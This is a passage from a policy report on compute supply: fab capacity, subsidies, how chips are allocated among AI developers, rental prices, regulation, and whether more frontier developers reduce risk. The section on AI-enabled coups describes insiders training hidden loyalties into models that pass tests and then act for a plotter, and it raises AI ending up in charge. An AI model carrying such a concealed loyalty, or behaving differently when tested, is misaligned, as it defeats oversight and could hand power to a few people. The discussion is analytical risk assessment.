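The total is plausible. In 2025 the industry association SEMI forecast that world capacity for chips of 7 nm and below would grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. At a steady growth rate, capacity would be about 1.09 million in 2026, and the Arizona fab's 24,000 would be 2.2% of that. But the percentage depends on the definition of "advanced". If only half of those wafers are of the fab's generation or newer, its share of them is more than 4%. The 24,000 is also an upper estimate of what the fab can make.

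Both percentages leave out Intel's fabs in Arizona and Oregon, so neither is the American share. Those fabs mostly make Intel's own processors, so they do little for companies that need a foundry. Nobody seems to have published a measured American share for 2026 that includes Intel.

The US chip industry's trade association projects that the country could reach at least 28% of the world's advanced capacity, by 2032 according to its original forecast. That will take much more building, since even at SEMI's lower world total for 2028, 28% is 392,000 wafers a month, or 16 fabs the size of the first one in Arizona. TSMC lists six Arizona fabs under way and says it will build several more, but it is also expanding in Taiwan, which will hold down the American share. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that a new fab there should start production in the first half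 of 2028.

### Japan, Europe and China

Japan is funding both an experienced foreign manufacturer and a new domestic one. It supported a TSMC fab in Kumamoto for older kinds of chip, which TSMC and its Japanese partners completed in 2024. TSMC is now building a more advanced fab next door. Japan has also backed Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that plans to start making 2 nm chips in 2027 with technology from IBM. By 2025 the government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen (roughly $11 billion) to it. Rapidus has never mass-produced chips, so in Goldberg and colleagues' model it can learn only from other companies' experience. It is the riskier investment, but if it succeeds it will add a new leading-edge foundry company as well as another site.

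The European Union hopes to raise over €43 billion through its Chips Act, compared with $52.7 billion for chips in the US CHIPS Act, according to *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026). The EU wants 20% of world chip production by 2030, but its auditors forecast in 2025 that it would reach only 11.7%. Intel cancelled a planned leading-edge fab in Germany that year, despite a promise of about €10 billion in state aid. TSMC is building a fab in Dresden, but it will make older types of chips that are no use for training frontier models.

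China has created three national chip funds since 2014, and the latest, from 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). Local governments spend a great deal more, which makes the total hard to measure. Goldberg and colleagues instead estimated subsidies from differences in production costs that wages, chip quality and the other factors in their model could not explain. After accounting for those factors, they estimated that costs from 2004 to 2019 were lower than in Taiwan by 6.3% in China, 6.6% in South Korea, 6.8% in Japan and 4.3% in the United States. China's estimated subsidies were therefore not unusually large, though the method counts any advantage missing from the model as a subsidy.

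Goldberg (2024) concludes that government support alone cannot guarantee success, and China's difficulty in reaching the leading edge is evidence for this. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. South Korea and Taiwan could get that technology because they were American allies. China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so its foundries have to make advanced chips with older equipment.

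### Why more wafers need not mean more AI chips

Many of the processors a fab makes have nothing to do with AI. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports that TSMC's Arizona site will make more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. If the average chip measures 100 square millimetres, about 640 fit on a wafer, and Apple's order takes up more than half of the fab's estimated output.

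AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so in the short run the scarcest of the three sets the total:

accelerators = the smallest of (processors, memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator, packaging capacity)

In a hypothetical supply chain, the only fab processes 24,000 wafers a month, each with 60 AI processors. At a 70% yield, that gives about 1 million working processors. Memory makers supply 4 million stacks, enough for 800,000 accelerators with five stacks each. Packaging plants can assemble 900,000 accelerators.

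| Monthly capacity, in accelerators | Processors | Memory | Packaging | Finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.0 million | 0.8 million | 0.9 million | 0.8 million |
| With a second fab | 2.0 million | 0.8 million | 0.9 million | 0.8 million |
| With 50% more memory as well | 2.0 million | 1.2 million | 0.9 million | 0.9 million |
| With twice the packaging as well | 2.0 million | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |

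The second fab costs over $20 billion and adds no accelerators until memory output rises too. Even then, packaging limits the increase to 100,000.

Chip supply chains have some flexibility. Designers can use fewer memory stacks or a simpler package, with some loss of performance, and high prices encourage manufacturers to expand production of whatever is scarce. But expansion takes years, and it depends mostly on TSMC for packaging and on three firms for high-bandwidth memory. A shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines would also limit what fab subsidies can achieve. If ASML, their only maker, cannot build more of them, a subsidised fab in Arizona gets machines that would otherwise have gone to another fab.

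*TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports that packaging was still a bottleneck for AI chips in July 2026. TSMC is turning the Taiwanese city of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging centres. The CHIPS Act did much less for packaging than for chipmaking. Borges, Deng and Heng calculate in *Tracking CHIPS Act Incentives* that about 95% of the incentives went to companies that make chips and 3% to firms that specialise in assembling, packaging and testing them. A separate programme awarded $1.4 billion for packaging technology. The packaging company Amkor has delayed its Arizona plant from 2027 to 2028. TSMC began early work on its own packaging plant there in 2026 and should open it by 2029. TSMC's Arizona fab already makes processors for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, but most of these processors will probably have to go to Asia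 for packaging until the two plants open.

Memory became scarce across the electronics industry in 2026. Android Authority reported in December that the market researcher IDC estimated supply agreements and fixed AI orders were taking about half of memory capacity. IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29% more than in 2025 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. High-bandwidth memory takes roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so each factory line that switches to it removes a lot of ordinary memory from the market.

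AI companies can pay more for memory than phone makers can, so much of the shortage affects phones and PCs, and these figures don't measure how many accelerators it prevented. They show that memory makers could not meet everyone's demand, a problem another processor fab would not have solved. Micron's award addresses memory supply, but its New York fab will open about four years too late for the 2026 shortage.

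### The arguments over the CHIPS Act

Defenders of the Act point to the private money that followed it. Companies had announced more than $540 billion of American chip investments when Borges and colleagues wrote, and the trade association's total has since passed $640 billion, or about $21 for each dollar of the $30.7 billion in grants. The association also expects total American capacity to triple within a decade.

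This ratio makes the programme look cheaper than it is. If all $640 billion qualified for a 25% tax credit, the credit would cost the government $160 billion, about five times as much as the grants. Some of the investment would have happened without the Act. But companies may have started some projects early because they expected the money. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found that from June 2021, more than a year before the Act passed, chipmakers were hiring in anticipation of subsidies. A comparison of investment before and after August 2022 would miss the Act's effect on any projects started early.

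Critics object that a grant can free a company's own money for other uses. *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* (Pollard and Brown, 2026) gives the example of GlobalFoundries, which received an award of up to $1.5 billion in 2024 and announced $500 million of share buybacks in 2026. The Act forbids companies to spend the grant on buybacks but does not stop them from using other money. Pollard and Brown add that Intel laid off 15,000 people in the year it won its award. They put the cost of the whole Act at $280 billion, but most of that is for research and programmes other than chip factories. Their objection about grants is a good argument for milestone payments, which at least tie the money to construction, although Intel no longer has to meet such milestones.

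Even these critics accept a narrow case for American fabs as insurance against war or a blockade. Pollard and Brown cite an estimate that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would cost the world economy $2.7 trillion. If a blockade has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $27 billion a year. Spread over 20 years, the Act's $39 billion costs about $2 billion a year, so the new fabs would justify that spending if they prevented about 7% of the expected loss. Including the tax credits raises that percentage considerably. TSMC's Arizona site makes about 2% of advanced wafers and has hardly any packaging of its own, so it probably could not prevent that much of the loss in 2026, but it might in the 2030s.

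### A safer supply for the same developers

A domestic fab can make chip supply more secure in two ways. TSMC's Arizona fabs make chip designers less dependent on production in Taiwan, though they still rely on TSMC. Intel's foundry and Samsung's Texas fab could give designers another manufacturer, if the chips are good enough. Akimitsu argues that industrial policy and export controls are the main tools for securing supply, because American competition authorities have no power over suppliers in other countries.

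Neither kind of security increases the number of AI developers. If Nvidia moves half its production from Taiwan to Arizona, it can sell the same chips to the same customers at about the same price. OpenAI and Google would benefit from the safer supply at least as much as a startup would, since they have more to lose from an interruption. A fab could help a new developer only if it increased the number of finished accelerators and some of the extra ones reached companies that could not get them before.

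## Who gets the additional chips

An AI chip passes through several companies before a developer can use it. At each step, a large customer can commit to spending more money over a longer period than a startup can, so new chips tend to go to the developers that already have the most.

### From foundry order to cloud lease

Chip designers make the first decision by reserving wafers, memory and packaging long before they need them, sometimes paying in advance. TSMC plans its capacity around those orders. By late 2025 Nvidia had committed about $50 billion to its suppliers. A new designer cannot match that, and a foundry would be taking a risk if it held scarce packaging capacity for one. A government that helped pay for a fab normally has no say in whose orders the fab fills.

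Nvidia then decides who gets its accelerators. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that the company tries to allocate chips fairly and avoids sending them to customers that are not ready to use them. Holding chips back from unready customers is sensible, but it favours companies that already have buildings and electricity. Personal access to Huang may also help. Oracle's Larry Ellison said the same year that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for chips over dinner.

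Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and can keep as many as they like. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that use Google's own models. The rest goes to Google DeepMind and to internal uses such as recommendations. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium chips on one Indiana campus.

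The last step is usually a cloud lease, where the length of the contract matters most. Anthropic's compute deals last from one to 20 years, according to Forlini. A cloud company can borrow against such a contract to build data-centre capacity for that customer. A startup that wants 500 chips for three months has to take whatever capacity is left.

The leading AI developers also book capacity from smaller clouds, an obvious alternative for startups. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) lists the commitments in Anthropic's draft prospectus, including $111 billion with Google's cloud, $110 billion with Amazon's, $31 billion with Microsoft's, and up to $86 billion with Nscale and Lambda, two much younger companies.

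### An entrant's data centre goes to an incumbent

The best-documented deal of 2026 moved chips from a recent entrant to an established developer. Before SpaceX took it over, xAI had built two large data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Bloomberg, SpaceX then had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other sites because of network delays and mismatched chips. In May, SpaceX rented the whole site to Anthropic.

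*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told investors about their deal. In June, SpaceX put the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips at both Colossus sites, or roughly $5.30 per chip-hour. Either company could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October, they had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. Neither company can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement or March 2027 on the other.

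SpaceX told US regulators that it could easily find other customers for the chips because frontier compute was scarce. But Anthropic could take all 325,000 chips at once, while renting them to startups in lots of 500 would take 650 contracts, each with a customer that might not be able to pay.

The effect on concentration in compute use is fairly large. Moving Colossus 1's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, with everything else held at December 2025 levels, raises the HHI for the five developers from about 2,220 to about 2,360. US agencies would presume that a merger with the same effect on market shares harmed competition. A lease does not trigger that presumption, and SpaceX was already planning to expand Colossus 2 far beyond the capacity it gave up.

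### Nvidia's credit for smaller clouds

Nvidia has its own reason to spread its chips more widely, because its largest customers are designing replacements for them. In July 2026 it offered AI cloud companies large numbers of chips without requiring full payment upfront. Nvidia collects its normal revenue on the chips and then a share of what the cloud company earns from renting them out (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later*). Nvidia said that young AI companies often could not get financing for compute even when they had long-term customers. The partners include Sharon AI and Firmus (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model*).

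Nvidia also guarantees some of these companies' financing. According to *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026), the aim is to help smaller clouds borrow while making Nvidia less dependent on hyperscalers. If a guarantee lets a cloud company borrow $1 billion at 7% instead of 12%, the company saves $50 million a year in interest. In August Nvidia also announced financing platforms with six investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion over time (Davison, 2026, *Nvidia and partners aim to unlock $500bn in AI infrastructure spending*).

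This is a larger sum than any public programme offers. It probably brings in new cloud companies, but it is less clear whether it brings in new frontier developers. A cloud company with a loan to repay will prefer a customer like Anthropic, and the published terms don't appear to require it to serve startups. Suppliers also extend credit to the leading developers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

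### How fast two developers could take over the supply

To show where recent growth would lead, Epoch AI starts OpenAI and Anthropic at 20% of the world's AI compute, close to their combined share at the end of 2025, and lets their compute grow fourfold a year while the world total triples. Their share after t years is

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

In this projection, that share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. The other users' share shrinks, but their compute still grows almost 50-fold over the five years, so they can do much more than before.

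Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. The two developers can outgrow the rest of the industry only while it has compute left for them to take. After that, their growth depends on how fast the world makes chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Fourfold growth from there would require spending to more than double each year, which Epoch AI considers possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

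The same formula can show what new fabs might change. Suppose they raised the growth of world compute from threefold to 3.5-fold a year. The result depends almost entirely on who buys the extra chips:

| Growth over five years | World compute (today = 1) | The two developers' compute | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World threefold a year, the two fourfold | 243 | 205 | 84% |
| World 3.5-fold, the two still fourfold | 525 | 205 | 39% |
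| World 3.5-fold, the two absorb extra supply in proportion | 525 | 443 | 84% |
| World threefold plus 10% more chips in year five, all for others | 267 | 205 | 77% |

Lowering the two developers' share in the fifth year from 84% to 39% would require more than twice as much compute as the world would otherwise have. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes about 2% of advanced wafers, so a 10% increase in compute is still a generous assumption for a subsidy programme. That increase would lower their share by only about seven percentage points, even if they got none of the additional chips.

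New fabs can therefore spread compute only if they add finished accelerators and the leading developers are limited by something other than chip supply. If OpenAI and Anthropic have run out of money or electricity, the extra chips will go to others who can pay for them. If the two are short of chips, they will probably buy the extra ones too. Anthropic seems to have been short of chips for much of 2026. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in a single quarter, at higher prices than under its long contracts.

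### Rental prices in 2026

Rental prices rose for most of the year and began to fall in the autumn. The price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% by May, and Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Nebius, one of the smaller AI clouds, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

SpaceX then cut its prices, according to a late-November report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Parekh (2026) summarises in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. Its hourly rent for each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in small clusters fell from about $15 to between $10 and $12. An index of actual rental deals showed rents down 24% since mid-October for Blackwell B300s and 16% since early November for the older H200s. Rents for another Blackwell chip, the B200, were still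 48% higher than in late August.

The level of prices is harder to establish than the direction. In mid-October, H100s cost $2.74 an hour to rent in one index of transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Parekh gives a market rate of $6.53 an hour for the H200 a month later. An H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory and should not cost more than twice as much, so either the indexes cover different kinds of contract or one of them is wrong.

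SpaceX's price cut helped small customers most. Its new price for small clusters is about what Anthropic and Google already paid, so small customers had been paying 25 to 55% more than the largest ones. Removing that difference improves entrants' position relative to the incumbents, which a price cut for all customers would not do.

The improvement may not extend to clusters large enough for frontier training. Musk said on 28 November that deployments of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). He was talking about his own company's prices and had an interest in reassuring investors, but the difference makes sense because chips in a training run exchange data constantly and need very fast connections. With 5,000 Blackwells, the hypothetical run of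 6 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 20 weeks, and a frontier run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than six years.

Nobody seems to have measured how the price swings affected universities. A research group with a fixed grant gets 23% fewer chip-hours when the price rises by 30%, and it cannot easily get the grant increased a few months later. Groups with free computing time on public machines avoided the price increase.

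### Rules that could steer the supply

Governments could also try to directly change who gets the chips. Most of the rules they would need are either only proposals or laws written for other purposes.

Reserving a share of commercial chips for small buyers would be the most direct approach, but no large chip-producing country appears to require it. The closest attempt was the American GAIN AI Act, which would have given buyers in the United States first refusal on advanced chips that Nvidia wanted to export to China and certain other countries. It would have favoured American buyers of any size, including the hyperscalers. Nvidia objected that American customers were not short of chips. The Senate included the act in a defence bill in 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final version.

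A reserved share of chips is of little use to buyers who cannot pay for it. According to Parekh, JPMorgan forecast in June that the industry would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027. At an assumed $20,000 each, a tenth of them would cost about $47 billion. Small buyers would also be tempted to resell their chips to OpenAI at a profit, so the government would have to ban resale and enforce the ban with checks.

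Canada tried this kind of reservation with radio spectrum. In 2008 it set aside 40 megahertz for new mobile phone companies and restricted them from reselling it to incumbents for five years. The reservation did bring in new companies. One of them, Mobilicity, became insolvent, and the incumbent Rogers bought it in 2015. Another, Videotron, is still competing, but it already had a profitable cable business to draw on.

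Some laws already attach conditions to fab subsidies, though not for this purpose. The CHIPS Act restricts recipients' expansion in China. The European Chips Act comes closer to controlling supply, because in a declared crisis the European Commission can make certain subsidised fabs put urgent orders first. When the Commission approved German aid for TSMC's Dresden fab in 2024, the fab's owners also agreed to serve any customer and to support small firms and universities. Neither requirement affects AI developers, because they do not buy wafers. A useful condition would have to apply to Nvidia, which gets no fab grant. TSMC could also refuse stricter terms, because its grant now covers only 2.5% of its planned American investment.

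Limits on exclusive contracts have the firmest legal basis. American and European competition law both prohibit exclusive deals that substantially harm competition, and European rules give no automatic protection to contracts that tie a buyer to one supplier for more than five years. But Anthropic can reserve very large amounts of compute from four or five suppliers without an exclusive contract with any of them. Regulators could instead limit the length or size of reservations, but lenders rely on those reservations when they finance many new data centres, so shorter contracts could mean fewer data centres.

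According to the OECD, enforcement has been limited so far. It is also slow. *Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026) argues that lawsuits after the event cannot keep up with technology markets. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025, by which time most AI chips in use in 2020 were obsolete.

The last option is a duty on cloud companies to treat customers fairly. In Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that preferential access, bundling, long contracts and opaque pricing make compute a barrier to competition. He wants everyone to have non-discriminatory access to essential inputs. *After the AI Crash* (2026) similarly proposes utility-style regulation. Europe's Data Act covers part of this. It requires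 cloud companies to let customers switch providers and bans switching fees from January 2027. This helps a startup leave a provider but does not guarantee it chips elsewhere.

Fair access is hard to define when chips are scarce. If every customer pays the same hourly price, the one with the largest budget still gets the most chips. Giving every customer an equal share would waste chips on companies with nothing to run on them. Regulators would need something in between, such as a published queue or a limit on bulk discounts that do not reflect lower costs.

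A discouraging precedent comes from Wheeler's own field, telecommunications. The American Telecommunications Act of 1996 made local phone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors, but he concludes in a February 2026 Brookings article that "scale won." Mergers reunited much of the old AT&T, which the government had broken up in 1984. But courts and regulators had weakened the leasing duties within a decade, so the Act may be better evidence about enforcement than about whether mandatory leasing can work.

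### What a fall in investment would do

A slump might do more to make chips available than any of these rules. Investors were worried about a glut by late November 2026. JPMorgan forecasts 43% more chips in 2027 than in 2026, and new American rules that stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia may free up others.

Entrants could benefit from chips that the leaders no longer want. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 per chip per hour, 23% below Parekh's market rate. That cluster could complete the hypothetical training run in five weeks for about $210 million. In a slump, the price could fall much further.

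But investors would cut the entrants' budgets at the same time. If the price of compute halves while a startup's funding falls by 70%, the startup can buy only 60% as much as before. Incumbents would suffer too. Anthropic's cloud commitments are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It has some protection, since $213.8 billion of its commitments are conditional or can be ended early, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and it had $131 billion on hand in October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Few startups or heavily indebted small clouds could survive as long as Anthropic.

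The strongest companies might then buy the others. Wheeler argues this in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), comparing AI with the American railways. Fortune (2026) reports that railway construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and that spending peaked at nearly 5% of GDP. J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

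The comparison works better for the companies than for their equipment. Bankrupt railways left track that trains could use for decades, and the telecoms crash of 2001 left cheap fibre-optic cable that later internet companies used for years. AI chips lose most of their value within about five years, so an entrant would have to find the money to buy them during the slump itself. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could be more useful leftovers than the chips, since anyone can keep running them after their developer has failed.

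Another difference is that railways depended on borrowing, while large technology companies paid for most AI data centres out of profits. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee in June that this was changing and that AI infrastructure increasingly relied on complex and opaque financial instruments. More debt makes it more likely that a fall in demand would lead to forced sales. The AI Now Institute expects the cloud owners to come out ahead in the long run because they can absorb losses in the meantime.

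Current merger law would not necessarily stop a company from buying a competitor that is about to fail. US agencies can accept such a purchase if the competitor cannot reorganise and has found no buyer that would be less harmful to competition. In a slump, many AI companies could meet those conditions at once. Sharma, an economist, wants competition authorities to act before a crash, partly for this reason. Sharma also opposes government stakes in AI companies because they would inflate the bubble.

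Governments could bid for the equipment themselves. *After the AI Crash* proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud. If 50,000 used H200s sold for $10,000 each, they would cost $500 million, less than Britain has put into its Sovereign AI fund. The government would also have to pay for the building and the electricity. It might overpay and so bail out the lenders, and Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to resist bailouts. Buying at a bankruptcy auction would reduce that risk. Since the chips would lose value every month, Congress would need to approve the money before a slump began.

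## Whether more frontier developers would be safer

Government funding could keep an additional frontier developer close to the leaders for years without making the public safer. Competition usually lowers prices, but the gravest dangers of advanced AI have little to do with prices. A new developer might stop the leader from abusing its power, but it could also cause a disaster itself.

### How a small group could take power

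*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a lead in AI could turn into control of a state. Seizing a country today requires soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and a coup can fail because enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do these people's jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

This could happen openly, if a head of state or company chief replaced staff with AI systems that obey one person. It could also happen in secret, if someone inside a developer trained a hidden loyalty into a model. The model would behave normally in tests, then act for whoever it was loyal to once an army depended on it. If it helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A small group might also keep the best model to itself and use it for hacking, weapons design or planning that nobody else could match.

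Exclusive access is most dangerous when one developer is far ahead. Davidson and colleagues think such a lead could develop quickly once AI does most AI research, because the leader's models would speed up its own progress. An early sign of this speedup is that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, though more code does not necessarily mean faster research.

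Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes two ways competitors would help. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.) A competitor's staff could recognise a hidden loyalty in a rival's model, and the competitor would have a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also pushes a leader to sell its best model before customers go elsewhere, so the rest of society gets nearly the same capabilities as the leader.

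Competition among developers protects better against a company's chief executive than against a head of state. The five developers whose compute Epoch AI has estimated are all American, so a president who could force one of them to cooperate might be able to force all five. An army that buys its AI from one supplier is exposed to any hidden loyalties in that AI, however many other suppliers exist. Each new developer also has insiders who could plant hidden loyalties in its systems.

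Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the argument depends on what future systems will be able to do. A comment on the *AI-enabled coups* post adds that plotters would have to trust their AI systems with power and could not easily use people to control those systems. A coup attempt could then end with the AI in charge. If so, preventing coups would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

### Racing, leaks and broken agreements

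The classic argument against more developers is that they will race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. In their model, a team can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine whether the result is safe. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks improves a team's chances of winning more than skill does.

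The model has one finish line and one winner, whereas real developers sell products for years and can lose customers after an accident. Forethought therefore also expects some "races to the top", in which companies scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he encourages this as Anthropic's chief executive by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company. If it is right, it supports having competitors, but two or three would be enough.

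There is better evidence that developers feel pressure to race. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Developers could feel this pressure without cutting safety work, and nobody seems to have measured whether they spend less on safety when they have more competitors.

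More developers also means more ways for dangerous capabilities to spread. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic could choose who got Mythos, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can't control who gets them, and most state-backed developers publish theirs. Weights can also be stolen. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that no AI company then met the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is the level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

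Switzerland's Apertus and India's Sarvam added almost no risk of this kind, because attackers could already download better models. A subsidised developer becomes dangerous in this way only if it gets close to the frontier, and the subsidy is meant to get it there.

The last objection is that agreements become harder. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Companies that meet year after year can escape the dilemma if they care enough about the future. Suppose n equal companies agree to slow down and share a yearly profit. One that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit for a year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If a company values a dollar of next year's profit at δ dollars today, it keeps the agreement when

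1 ÷ (n × (1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1 ÷ n

With three companies, each must value a dollar received next year at 67 cents or more today. That minimum rises to 88 cents with eight companies and 98 cents with fifty. A company that expects to win everything or go bankrupt within a year will value next year's dollar at much less.

Economists use this formula to explain why price cartels break down. The same effect that protects customers from price-fixing makes a voluntary slowdown unstable. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of concentrated power, grants that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate. A law binding every developer would avoid this problem, at least within one country.

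### One central project

A government worried about competition between frontier developers could merge them into one project. Forethought considered this for Western countries and found it "very unclear" whether it would be good or bad, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad.

A merger would end racing between Western companies, though teams within the project could still compete. Its effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling the five American developers' compute would give the project about 3.5 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, as in the earlier example, the project would reach any given capability at most five or six months sooner. It could use those months to slow down later, at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and if politicians had sold the project as a way to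 beat China, it would be hard to stop.

Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money and government help to protect them, but it would also be the world's most valuable target.

Forethought's deciding reason for opposing a single central project is the risk of concentrated power. A government could require the project to sell access widely and submit to checks, but it could later drop those requirements more easily than it could abolish competitors. Forethought's judgement also depends on its view that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who puts that chance at 50% could accept the same arguments and still prefer one project, if it would be more careful.

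Belfield proposes a compromise, a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. He ranks it against private projects and a purely national one:

| Property | Private companies | One national project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure against theft | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Unlikely to cause racing | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
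| Unlikely to cause conflict | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Hard to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven properties because several elected governments would have to agree on what it does. But the rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and the project's last place for feasibility may outweigh the rest. His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, whose costs are shared among allies. He calls it notorious for overruns. The companies would also have to give up control of a business that investors now value very highly.

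Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might become a kind of world government, a coalition of democracies should run it under a temporary arrangement, with fixed voting power for each country. Such a project would give up the check that outside competitors provide and rely entirely on its members to restrain one another.

### How many would be enough

The benefits of an extra developer shrink as the number grows, while some of the risks keep adding up. A simple formula shows the pattern:

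risk = a × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first part is the chance that the leader tries to abuse its power (a) and is stopped by none of its n − 1 competitors, each of which has probability q of stopping it. The rest is the chance that a disaster is caused by at least one of the n developers, each of which has probability p of causing one. The table uses invented values of 10% for a, 50% for q and 1% for p.

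| Frontier developers | Unchecked abuse of power | At least one disaster | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| 50 | almost 0% | 39.5% | 39.5% |

With these values the sum is lowest at four developers. If each has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the best number is two, and if the chance is 0.1%, it is seven. Someone who considers unchecked power ten times as bad as a disaster would also choose seven at the original values. The formula assumes that developers act independently and are equally careful. The best number would be smaller if developers raced, because p would rise with n, or if a government controlled all of them, because the extra checks would be worth less.

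The step from one frontier developer to three changes the most. It creates the first outsiders who understand frontier models well enough to catch the leader cheating, and it gives governments and customers alternatives. It also starts a domestic race, since a single developer has only foreign competitors. Three companies could still agree to slow down fairly easily, or collude against their customers.

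Going from five frontier developers to eight would hardly change the risk of unchecked power if the new developers were in the same country as the existing ones. The risk would fall more if they were elsewhere, because no single government could then control all eight. Thieves would have three more targets, and the number of pairs of companies that have to trust each other would rise from 10 to 28.

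Going from eight frontier developers to fifty would mainly affect oversight. Belfield sees an advantage in international rules being able to focus on the five to ten biggest companies, and fifty would stretch any inspectorate. At $4 billion a year each, a tenth of Anthropic's recent compute spending, the 42 additional developers would cost $168 billion a year. Most of them would be followers, which spread capabilities without constraining the leader.

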